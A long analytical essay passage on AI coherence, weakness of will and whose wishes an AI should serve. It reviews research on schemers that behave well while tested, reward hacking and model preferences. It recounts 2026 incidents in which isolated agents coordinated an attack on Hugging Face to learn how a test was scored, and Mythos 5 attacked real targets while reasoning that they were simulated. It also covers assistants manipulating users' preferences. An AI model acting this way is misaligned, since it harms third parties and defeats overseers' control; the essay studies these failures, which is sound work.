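If the smoker lights one cigarette in a hundred evenings, her squared bias is 0.0001 and her variance is 0.0099, so her error-incoherence is 0.99. Yet most people would call her very consistent. The critique makes the same point with an AI model whose variance is 0.001 and whose bias is a millionth, and challenges the idea that its high incoherence score should reassure anyone that it won't pursue goals contrary to ours. At the other extreme, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything scores as perfectly coherent, as one of the paper's authors accepted.

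The author thought the nearly perfect model would be much better to have, because when it did pursue a goal that nobody had trained it to pursue, its efforts would not add up across copies or over time. That is reasonable if the model's behaviour in tests is typical. It may not be if the model is a schemer, meaning one that behaves well while people are watching and pursues its own aims later. The author expected a schemer to show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about something its developers didn't want. The critic, in a reply to a commenter, wrote that a schemer would look friendly and "incoherent" while researchers were measuring it. The critic's view is stronger, because the ratio describes only the errors that researchers observe, and they would see only ordinary mistakes from a schemer that passed every test of its goals.

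Variation isn't always error, either. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably so that opponents can't exploit a pattern. A researcher who compared each of the player's moves with one fixed "correct" move would find a lot of variance, but might find very little in the player's winnings over a long evening. The score therefore depends on which target the researcher chooses.

One commenter who took the work more seriously argued that a very capable system with the wrong goal should fail consistently, because it would be able to achieve that goal. Scattered failures are then a reason to doubt that training produces such systems. But the same commenter thought a well-calibrated account would call the results "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI, which is about as much as the results can support.

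The paper also predicts that the failures of advanced AI will sometimes resemble industrial accidents, and that consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal is less likely. In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. The critic objected that nobody could extrapolate from experiments on small models to the inner workings of a superintelligence. A co-author replied that regular relationships between model size and error have often held from toy systems to intelligent ones, and that such measurements are better predictors than thought experiments. This is a reasonable defence of using error-incoherence in current models to forecast error-incoherence in future ones. But the dispute is about whether future systems will have stable goals, and nobody has measured how closely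 that is related to error-incoherence.

The paper's analysis also allows for consistent failure. It separates two kinds of bias. The first is the gap between what the model does and its training objective, and the second is the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. Hägele and colleagues expect variance and the first kind of bias to shrink towards zero as models become more capable. The second kind would remain, because a more capable model would only learn a badly chosen objective more thoroughly. They conclude that research on badly specified objectives and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted, becomes relatively more important.

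They conceded a good deal to their critics. One author wrote that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The team had not studied other things the word might mean, such as how few errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single attempt are consistent with each other. In a later reply, one of the authors apologised for the blog post, which the team had written much more hastily than the paper, and called parts of it sloppy. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence", while the current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence". The blog post originally said that scale doesn't imply "supercoherence", and now says only that scale doesn't imply more coherent errors. They have changed their conclusion less than their terminology, since the paper's abstract still includes the prediction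 about misaligned goals.

### Fitting together and getting things done

One commenter distinguished two qualities that people call coherence. Relative coherence is how well a thing's parts work together, compared with how well they could. Absolute coherence is the ability to direct many parts at a task. Google was probably more coherent in the relative sense when it had fewer than ten employees, but it can do far more now. Similarly, a baby directs its few possible actions quite efficiently towards food and sleep, while the adult it becomes has dozens of projects, many of which don't help one another.

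The smoker shows poor relative coherence in the evenings. Running a hospital would take a great deal of absolute coherence, but she could have that and still smoke. Learning can even increase absolute coherence while reducing relative coherence. A student who memorises some theorems can solve more problems, but the new knowledge may connect with little else she knows.

This helps explain why the two sides misunderstand each other. The survey's raters were probably judging something close to relative coherence, and they may have been right that it often declines as intelligence grows. People who fear powerful AI are mostly worried about absolute coherence. The commenter imagines a young civilisation of orcas choosing its neighbours. The orcas would be much safer beside a roundworm than beside a human, even though the roundworm might be more coherent in the relative sense.

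### Longer and longer tasks

Developers are trying hard to produce absolute coherence, because a model that can't stay coherent through a long task is of limited use to their customers. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures something close to it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, the time skilled people typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's original plot showed the horizon doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added far longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some abilities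 were still growing exponentially.

Five doublings turn a one-hour horizon into 32 hours. Suppose a task has 32 one-hour stages, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the whole task. A model that got through each stage half the time would finish about one such task in 4 billion. To finish half of them, it would have to get through each stage 97.9% of the time. A mistake is less likely to ruin a real task, because a model can often notice it and go back, though noticing mistakes is part of the ability to complete long tasks.

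Hägele and colleagues ran their experiments in the summer of 2025, more than a year before METR's update. They observed that variance usually builds up over a long sequence of actions unless something corrects it, so models that complete longer tasks must make fewer errors or recover from more of them. Models have since learned to carry out much longer tasks, despite whatever kinds of errors they made in 2025.

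The two results are compatible, because a time horizon doesn't measure whether failures are consistent. Suppose a model completes half of its attempts at tasks of a certain length. Its error-incoherence is 0.5 if it has an even chance on every task, and 0 if it always completes half of the tasks and never completes the others. METR would report the same time horizon in both cases. Time horizons therefore can't show whether the 2025 findings hold for current models. To find out, researchers would have to give those models the same long tasks many times.

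Time horizons are also less exact than they look. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A rise from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, the true value of a reported 10-hour horizon could be as low as about 4 hours or as high as 23.

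Models do worse when their answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI and its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

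Every test on which Hägele and colleagues calculated bias gave the model a goal. The results therefore show how steadily a model pursues a goal it has been given, but are much weaker evidence about whether it has settled goals of its own. The team also asked models some safety questions without answer options. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how much a model's replies to the same question varied. The variation generally grew with the length of the reasoning, as it had in the other tests. But without an agreed right answer they could not measure bias, so they could not calculate what share of the error came from this variation.

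## Do AI models act on the values they state?

A model can steadily pursue the goal in its instructions without having settled goals of its own. Researchers look for such goals by asking models what they prefer, and some then check whether the models act on those preferences.

### Measuring what a model prefers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 language models two of these at a time, asked which the model would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came first, and recorded how often it chose each outcome.

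They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

Here Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If a parrot has an average utility of 1 and an umbrella 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time.

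Any behaviour maximises some utility function if we can redefine the outcomes afterwards. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the outcomes beforehand, so their function could have fitted badly, and it did fit worse for smaller models. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in less than 1%.

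Hägele and colleagues measured mistakes rather than preferences, so their seemingly opposite finding need not contradict this one. The paired choices are weaker evidence of completeness than of transitivity, because a model has to choose one even when it can't compare the two outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues found some alarming preferences in GPT-4o. Its choices about different numbers of lives implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers add that the model may deny favouring any country's people if asked outright. Its answers to these two kinds of question can therefore conflict even before it acts, and it isn't obvious which answers express its values.

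GPT-4o's choices about delayed payments fitted hyperbolic discounting, the pattern that leads people to reverse their plans. The model will never spend the money, so it may simply have learned the pattern from human writing.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. But the models only had to name a painting, so this doesn't show that they would do anything to save one.

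### Working for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They first repeated the paired choices with seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved among people of a given religion or nationality, or animals of a given species. They fitted a ranking to some of each model's choices, and it predicted the others correctly 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% of the time for every model and type of outcome.

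Then they had the models write essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's piece won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the two pieces without seeing what the sponsor had promised, for a total of 8,400 comparisons.

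Zhou and Ackerman ran three other comparisons to check that something could change the quality of the writing:

| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won, leaving out ties |
|---|---|
| Promise a preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| Add an appeal to make a real effort | 76.8% |
| Call the model "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promise a harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

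Appeals for effort made a clear difference in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while preferred outcomes made a clear difference in none. For example, the appeals made the failure reports about 66 words longer, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two words. So the models could write better, and the judges could tell when they did.

Making the preferred outcome much better than the alternative also didn't improve the essays. The models wrote no better with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than in a competition with nothing at stake. Zhou and Ackerman also let the models reason before writing, which made no difference.

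The 95% confidence interval for the main result is 48.7% to 53.6%, which is consistent with a small effect but not with one nearly as large as the effect of an appeal. I think this is good evidence that paired choices don't reveal what motivates a model on their own.

This result is weaker evidence that models have no values. A conscientious translator does equally careful work for a charity she admires and one she finds pointless, but that doesn't mean she has no preference between them. Models may behave the same way, because training rewards them for good work regardless of its purpose. The comparison is imperfect, since the appeals showed that the models had not been doing their best. Perhaps they write to an ordinary standard unless asked for more.

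The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed. Harmful outcomes made the writing worse in the same kind of competition, so Zhou and Ackerman can argue that the models weren't ignoring the promises. But the researchers chose those outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, and a model could react to the wording of a promise without believing it. The researchers also left out the most advanced models because of the cost.

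The result also isn't a case of akrasia, which is acting against one's own judgement about what to do. A model can rank one outcome above another without judging that it should write a better essay. A person would easily make that second judgement if lives really depended on the essay, but nobody in these experiments asked the models whether they thought they should try harder.

### When preferences do predict behaviour

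Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found a closer connection in some settings. They asked five leading models to compare 72 potential donation recipients, two at a time, and separately to rank half of the recipients in one list. The rankings from the two methods agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. In separate conversations, the researchers posed as a user who wanted advice on where to give money.

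All five models recommended the recipients they preferred, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This matters because giving advice is a large part of what these models do, and someone who followed it would send money to the recipients the model preferred. The result may still seem unsurprising, since "which should I donate to?" is nearly the same question as "which do you prefer?", and the prompt acknowledged that the decision was subjective. The models also more often refused to advise when they liked the recipients less.

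On other tasks, the connection was weak or absent. Slama and colleagues had the models answer yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would earn donations for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. In the model with the strongest effect, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. On longer tasks that required software tools, no model showed a detectable effect, though these tests were too small to rule out a slight one.

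Slama and colleagues offer two explanations. Training to be helpful may suppress preferences that would otherwise affect the work, in which case they could reappear in ambiguous situations or in models with less of that training. Or the preferences may be shallow associations from the training data, consistent enough to produce a ranking but too weak to affect much else. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers also minimised the models' reasoning, so they didn't test whether a model would pursue its preferences deliberately.

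A model's answer can predict its conduct very well when the question is about the act itself. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in invented situations where it had to either do something harmful or abandon a goal from its instructions. When they first made it choose between the two options with a single letter, its choice almost perfectly predicted the action it then took. More important goals pushed it towards harm, and more serious harms pushed it towards refusal. The two effects were additive, and together they explained over half of the variation in conflicts the researchers had held back.

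But the model was also more likely to refuse when the conflict came with a fictional story, and more likely to do harm when it had to respond by using a tool instead of writing a reply. Similarly, we could better predict whether the smoker will smoke in the evening by asking if she would light a cigarette someone handed her than by asking how highly she values her health. Even then, her answer might change once she was on the balcony.

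### Stated values and chosen actions

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) compared models' statements about general values with their choices between specific actions. They took 56 values from a standard psychological list, such as honesty and social power, and placed each in 132 scenarios, one for each combination of 12 countries and 11 topics. For each value in each scenario, they prepared one action that expressed the value and one that went against it, 14,784 actions in all. They asked models how far they agreed with the value and, in a separate task, to choose between the two actions.

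In one case about health in Nigeria, GPT-4o-mini rejected social power as a value but chose an action that expressed it. One example of such an action in the data is deciding which health care provider the family will use and making sure everyone complies. A person could reject social power and still do that, perhaps because someone has to organise the appointments.

Shen and colleagues measured how well models' stated values matched their actions, using an F1 score on which 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 0.564, and GPT-3.5-turbo scored lowest, at 0.179. These scores make the gap look wider than it is. GPT-4o-mini's stated values and actions conflicted in 1,144 of 7,392 cases, or about 15%. The F1 score seems to leave out the many cases where a model endorsed a value and also chose the action that expressed it, because Shen and colleagues treated disagreement with a value as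 the result to be detected.

Several models' stated values matched their chosen actions less well in African and Asian scenarios than in North American and European ones. One possible reason is that a model answers the question about values for itself and the question about actions as it imagines a local person would. In both tasks the model only selects an option from a list, so the gap is between two kinds of answer rather than between an answer and actual behavior.

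*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used games with payoffs, where choices have consequences at least within the game. It predicted models' choices in the final round from the preferences they had expressed beforehand. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would make for itself. Poor planning can't explain these errors, because there are no later rounds to plan for.

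Only one of these projects is designed to measure weakness of will. In *The Seeds of Scheming*, Yang (2025) observes that language models may "know" a correct answer but fail to act on it, and proposes an Akrasia Benchmark to measure how often a model's response contradicts its earlier commitment. The benchmark has four prompting conditions (Baseline, Synonym, Temporal and Temptation), and Yang intends it to compare models' "self-control" and the effects of different temptations. Yang calls this version, published in a four-page workshop paper, preliminary.

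The benchmark's definition is closer to Holton's account of weakness of will, as a failure to keep a resolution, than to akrasia. A model that contradicts its earlier commitment may have changed its mind, lost track of what it said, or never had a view. If replacing one word with a synonym changes its answer, it seems most likely that the model never had a view. The Temptation condition is a more promising test of akrasia, but a tempted model has acted against its judgement only if it still holds that judgement when it gives in.

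### Two incidents in July 2026

These experiments used artificial tasks. In two incidents in the summer of 2026, AI agents acted outside the tests their developers and evaluators had set, and both incidents left records of the agents' reasoning.

The first began when OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test was scored. Some recognised that this was outside the scope of their task and joined anyway. Großmann quotes one that noted this and continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

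METR's investigators had to rely on other AI systems, which often made mistakes, to read most of the agents' very long transcripts. The quotations are therefore better evidence that agents reasoned this way than of how often they did.

The second incident involved Anthropic's model Mythos 5 during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it tried to attack a software project unrelated to the test. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says this caused no real-world harm.

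Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation with no internet access. They gave the model a summary of its earlier work as its memory, then added more and more evidence that the person it was about to attack was real and had no part in the test. At each stage, they either let the model continue or asked it about the attack. When asked after about four additions, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After sixteen additions, it still attacked in every run where they let it continue. When they also added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

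In a comparison of seven models, six often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, though. When the models were asked only whether the person was real, just three showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct.

### Is any of this akrasia?

To count as akrasia, an act must go against a judgement that the same agent still holds.

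The agent that Großmann quotes comes close, because the observation about scope and the decision are in the same piece of reasoning. But "outside intended scope" describes what the developers wanted. The agent itself concluded that it should continue, and it did. Similarly, if the smoker concluded that she should smoke because everyone else was, even though her doctor would disapprove, she would be acting on a bad argument. The agent was misaligned in the usual sense, because it failed to meet its developers' standard, but the quotation doesn't show that it failed to meet its own.

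It is harder to identify a single agent in the Mythos 5 experiment. The run that called the attack harmful and the run that attacked started from the same summary, but they were separate. Agolli argues that two answers to two different prompts don't by themselves justify talk of akrasia, and the same applies to an answer and an action. Psychologists also ask people at one time and watch them at another, as Read and van Leeuwen did with snacks, but a person who chose fruit last week can remember doing so when the chocolate arrives. The run that attacked could not remember calling the attack harmful, because only the other run had done so.

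However, the twins are nearly identical, so the answer shows what the attacking run would probably have said if asked. The attacking run had the knowledge available but may not have been using it. Aristotle gave the same explanation for people who say the right thing and do the wrong one. The models' written reasoning also suggests that they weren't using the knowledge, since only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, ever mentioned possible harm to real people or systems.

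When models did mention harm, they often added that the people or the setting were simulated. Mythos 5 gave bad reasons for this. For example, it treated a file that any programmer who uses an AI assistant might have as evidence that the person was an AI agent. The reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues classed as clearly invalid always favoured the conclusion that the person was simulated, and the researchers suggest that the model was engaging in "motivated reasoning". If so, the model resembles the people McIntyre describes who persuade themselves that a resolution no longer applies. They aren't akratic, because they no longer think they should keep it.

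The model was right that the follow-up runs were simulated, but it couldn't have learned this from the reasons it gave. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment.

The three runs in which the model ignored the section telling it not to attack look most like weakness of will. The summary appeared to be the model's record of its own earlier work, so the section could have looked like a resolution it had made. But researchers had written it, and in one of these runs the model noticed that its notes contradicted each other. In the other 22 runs, a plain reminder was enough to keep the model from attacking, although sixteen pieces of evidence had not been. This suggests that the model usually failed to draw the conclusion itself but acted on it when reminded.

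### Other explanations

If separate contexts explain the gap between a model's stated values and its actions, the model works out that an attack is harmful only when a question leads it to. Asking about harm in the middle of the task should change what it does next. This explanation fits the effect of the reminder well, but it doesn't account for why the runs that did consider harm so often dismissed it.

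Role-play might explain why a model acts against the values it states. A model that thinks it is a contestant in a hacking exercise will tend to treat everyone as part of the exercise, and Mythos 5 did call the people it was attacking "personas". A role can also change how a model performs, since calling models "world-class" improved their writing. But role-play is a less satisfying explanation when the model repeatedly writes in its own notes that the person is real.

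A third explanation is that the model has been trained to say an attack would be harmful when asked directly, but this answer has little influence on anything else it does. Järviniemi and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that the training meant to align Mythos 5 carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. To test this, they would need details of that training. People also learn what to say about smoking from parents and doctors, so a judgement can be taught and still be sincere. A smoker's judgement is more than a slogan if it leads her to buy nicotine patches or sign a deposit contract. Researchers could look for something comparable in a model, for instance by letting it choose restrictions for its next run.

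The remaining explanation is that the model has competing goals, and finishing the task outweighs avoiding harm. The agent that wrote "task impossible" seems to have faced this kind of conflict, and Jaipersaud and Creager's model did more harm when its assigned goal was more important. Competing goals don't rule out akrasia, since the smoker has them too. If the model proceeds because it concludes that the task matters more, it is acting on a bad judgement. It would be akrasia if the model concluded that it should stop and proceeded anyway.

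These explanations can be true together, and I suspect several are. The evidence so far fits missing or distorted judgements better than judgements that a model held but acted against. To find a clear case of a model acting against its own judgement, researchers would have to ask for its overall decision during the run, just before it acts, and look for runs in which it decides to stop but carries on without giving a reason for changing its mind. They would also need some assurance that the model's written reasoning reflects what is driving its behaviour.

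## What an AI should serve when a person is divided

Even an AI that always acted on its own judgement would need to know whose wishes to serve, and one person's wishes can conflict. Suppose the smoker tells her assistant in the morning that she has quit and would like its help, then asks it at nine that evening to order a packet of cigarettes. The assistant can't do what she wants without some way to tell which request expresses it.

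### Three ways to serve her

*The self-unalignment problem* offers a toy model of such a person, in which she has several parts, each with its own goals or motivations. The parts share one picture of the world, and a procedure turns their goals into action, much as a vote turns many preferences into one decision. The smoker might have a part that craves nicotine, a part that cares about her lungs, and a part that likes ten quiet minutes on the balcony.

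The assistant could serve the output of the procedure by doing whatever she ends up asking for, so at nine it orders the cigarettes. This respects her choices but neglects any part of her that keeps losing the vote. It may also be unstable, because an assistant trained to win approval could learn how her parts combine and then change the balance between them. Kulveit gives the example of someone who asks for help being more productive at work. Friends, family, sport and art all compete with work, so the assistant could meet the request by making the person stop caring about them. Similarly, it could spare the smoker a lot of regret by weakening her wish to quit.

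Another option is to serve the parts directly, by working out what each one wants and finding a better bargain than the smoker's own. The assistant might order nicotine gum and suggest that she still spend ten minutes on the balcony. That seems sensible, but it isn't what she asked for, and other bargains can stray much further from a person's request. Kulveit imagines an AI that is asked to help someone choose a holiday with a partner. It simulates years of the person's inner dialogue, concludes that they really want to break up, and books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel. By similar reasoning, an assistant that traced the smoker's habit to her stressful job might resign from the job on her behalf.

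The remaining option is to train a model to represent all of her, including the parts, the procedure and her picture of the world, and then presumably let it think for longer than she can. Kulveit regards this as roughly what happens when developers ignore the problem. But extra thinking may not strengthen every part equally. A craving is easy to represent, while the many things she wants her health for are hard to compute. Whether the assistant ordered the cigarettes could then depend more on how the model happened to scale than on what she wanted.

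A theorem by Andrew Critch shows how a rule that looks fair can come to favour one side. It concerns Pareto optimal policies, under which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. When the parties have different beliefs, such a policy must over time favour whoever better predicts what the machine will observe. Suppose the part of the smoker that wants to quit expects her to succeed every night, while the part that craves nicotine expects her to fail. If she usually fails, the policy gives more weight to the craving because that part's prediction was right. Kulveit calls this "somewhat cruel", and it does seem wrong, since being too hopeful about quitting doesn't make her wish to quit less worth serving.

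For most requests, such as ordering a light bulb, the three options agree. When they disagree, almost any behaviour can count as aligned under some interpretation. Kulveit's example is Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that declared its love for a reporter and urged him to leave his wife. The reporter presumably wanted to stay married, but he also wanted a shocking story, which Sydney gave him.

### Looking for her real preference

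The smoker wants not to want cigarettes, so the assistant could let what Frankfurt calls second-order desires, or desires about desires, break the tie and refuse her request. For this to work, only her second-order desires have to agree with each other, but they may not, since she may also wish she were less ruled by resolutions. Kulveit objects that this method just moves the conflict up a level, where there may be many stable combinations of desires and second-order desires. The assistant could also manipulate her, because making her ashamed of her craving would strengthen the second-order desire it was using as its guide.

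Behavioural economists have tried another approach to conflicting choices. If someone's choices vary for no good reason, they treat some of them as mistakes and reconstruct what the person would have chosen without errors of reasoning. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) examine this method, called preference purification, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. In the version they attribute to Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, the corrected person has full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Sunstein and Thaler use the idea to defend nudges, which steer people by changing how options appear without removing any. For example, a cafeteria director might put fruit at the front because customers tend to take whatever is there.

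Infante and colleagues argue that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a shell of faulty psychology, and that psychology gives no support for the existence of such an agent. In an experiment they describe, students who had been given a coffee mug put a median price of $7.12 on it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Having just received a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

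Infante and colleagues test whether better reasoning would settle such cases by imagining Joe, who takes cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. They give him Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and every available fact, but leave his feelings unchanged. He knows exactly what the cake will do to his health and how much he will enjoy it. If those facts don't determine which option is better overall, he makes no error by taking whichever is at the front. He then has a gap in his preferences, like the traveller who can't compare Lisbon and Barcelona, and an economist has no hidden preference to recover.

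The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that it is sometimes plain what a person really prefers. If Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can say he would really prefer fruit. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answered that Joe's regrets may depend on where he is. In front of the mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had reached the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. Asking Joe which moment represents his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when he gives it.

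The objection that purifying preferences means inventing a rational agent inside the person is strong when a smoker's judgement has changed by the time she asks for cigarettes. It is much weaker if she is akratic and still thinks she shouldn't smoke as she asks for them. Her earlier and later judgements then agree, so the assistant doesn't have to invent one. It can ask whether she thinks she should have the cigarettes. "Yes, I've changed my mind" and "No, but order them anyway" describe different situations, though she may not always answer honestly. Infante and colleagues, who raise the objection, allow that a model with two competing systems may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit.

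Purification demands more coherence than any other proposal here, since it assumes that complete and stable preferences exist somewhere in the person. One could drop the inner agent and look for consistent preferences close to the person's actual ones, but several sets may be equally close, as they were for the academic with the circular contracts. Purification also makes paternalism, or overriding people for their own good, harder to notice. A parent who limits a toddler's chocolate admits to overruling the child, but a planner who has "purified" someone's preferences can claim to be following them.

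Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest practice called regularisation. An economist whose model assumes one home per person may have to pick an address for someone who has two, without claiming that the person truly lives there. Similarly, an assistant could tell the smoker that it was prioritising her morning request, without claiming that it was what she really wanted.

### What she would want if she knew more

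Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) starts with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Giving him box A does what he asked but doesn't really help him. Yudkowsky proposes that a very powerful AI should act on the wishes humanity would have if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were closer to who they would like to be, where those wishes agree.

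How far to trust such an extrapolation depends on three measures. Spread is how unpredictable it is. Distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as she is now. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if she got one but would complain if she didn't. A smoker who resents her assistant for refusing her cigarettes, and regrets smoking them when it complies, is muddled in this way. Her wish to be free of the craving could resolve the muddle, because the proposal takes into account the person she wishes she were. The distance may also be short, if she would readily agree once somebody reminded her of the morning.

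The proposal can therefore work for a person who isn't fully coherent, as long as her extrapolated wishes agree well enough to give an answer. If there is too much spread and muddle, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. Warnings should also count for more than positive instructions. If our distant future selves greatly valued cheesecake for reasons we couldn't grasp, that might justify protecting existing cheesecakes, but not making everybody fill their lives with them. For the smoker, this supports warning her about tomorrow's regret much more than reorganising her life.

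Yudkowsky saw the risk of paternalism. He thinks that in everyday life, people helping a friend shouldn't extrapolate beyond what the friend would readily accept, and should defer if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees. By this rule, someone who had reminded the smoker of her resolution would hand over the packet if she still wanted it. But Yudkowsky doesn't apply this rule to superhuman AI, because obeying a disastrous wish after a warning could be little better than murder. An AI that may overrule protests has to extrapolate very accurately, and nobody knows how to build one that does. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the difficulty of implementation as a main problem, along with the possibility that human values don't converge. Yudkowsky called his own essay on the idea obsolete two days after writing it, because he had confused a starting point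 that humanity could revise with a description of a nice place to live. Kulveit thinks the idea is "barking up the right tree" but is far from something an engineer could use as a training objective.

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* looks to biology for a firmer definition of human values, proposing that they are the evolved adaptations that shape which outcomes people prefer. These adaptations clearly weigh against killing everyone and in favour of fairness, but they don't rank every outcome, and on many other questions they are vague or allow different answers. The proposal therefore doesn't require people to be coherent, and it is compatible with many utility functions. But it depends on much future research, because evolutionary psychology is nowhere near a full account of what people value.

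This definition helps least in cases like the smoker's. Evolution gave people a love of sugar and fat that can now kill them. The theory can explain that love, but it doesn't settle whether an AI should indulge it. The post says that societies usually leave people alone when the stakes are low and turn to nagging, warning labels and nudges as the stakes rise, and that most people want this. For the hard cases, though, it relies on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, so it needs something close to the proposal it was meant to replace.

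A commenter objected that evolved values conflict with one another and include ambition, a drive for dominance and tribal loyalty, which would be dangerous to copy into an AI. The term "maladaptive" also creates a risk of paternalism, because it can sound like a finding about what is good for a person when it refers to reproductive success. By that standard, contraception could look like a mistake.

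### Changing her instead of serving her

An assistant can close the gap between what it does and what a person wants by changing what the person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If developers had trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it might have learned to soothe her worries about her health, so that she ended up eating badly and feeling content.

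Their mathematical model lets the reward function depend on a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the AI's actions can change. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He rates this at −100 at first, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates it at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is 0 after two rounds and +100 after three, and it keeps rising. Over any period longer than two rounds, the system's best policy is therefore always to show him the theories. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks implicitly pursue this kind of objective.

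Judging everything by Bob's initial ratings would protect him if he started out in his ordinary state of mind. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would have the system keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Three of them might work out like this for the smoker:

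| Whose ratings the assistant uses | What it might do |
|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | Soothe her worries until she enjoys every cigarette |
| Hers when it first met her | Hold her to quitting, or keep her smoking if she was content to smoke then |
| Those of every state of mind she could be in, each compared with doing nothing | Nothing, because in some states of mind she would resent any help |

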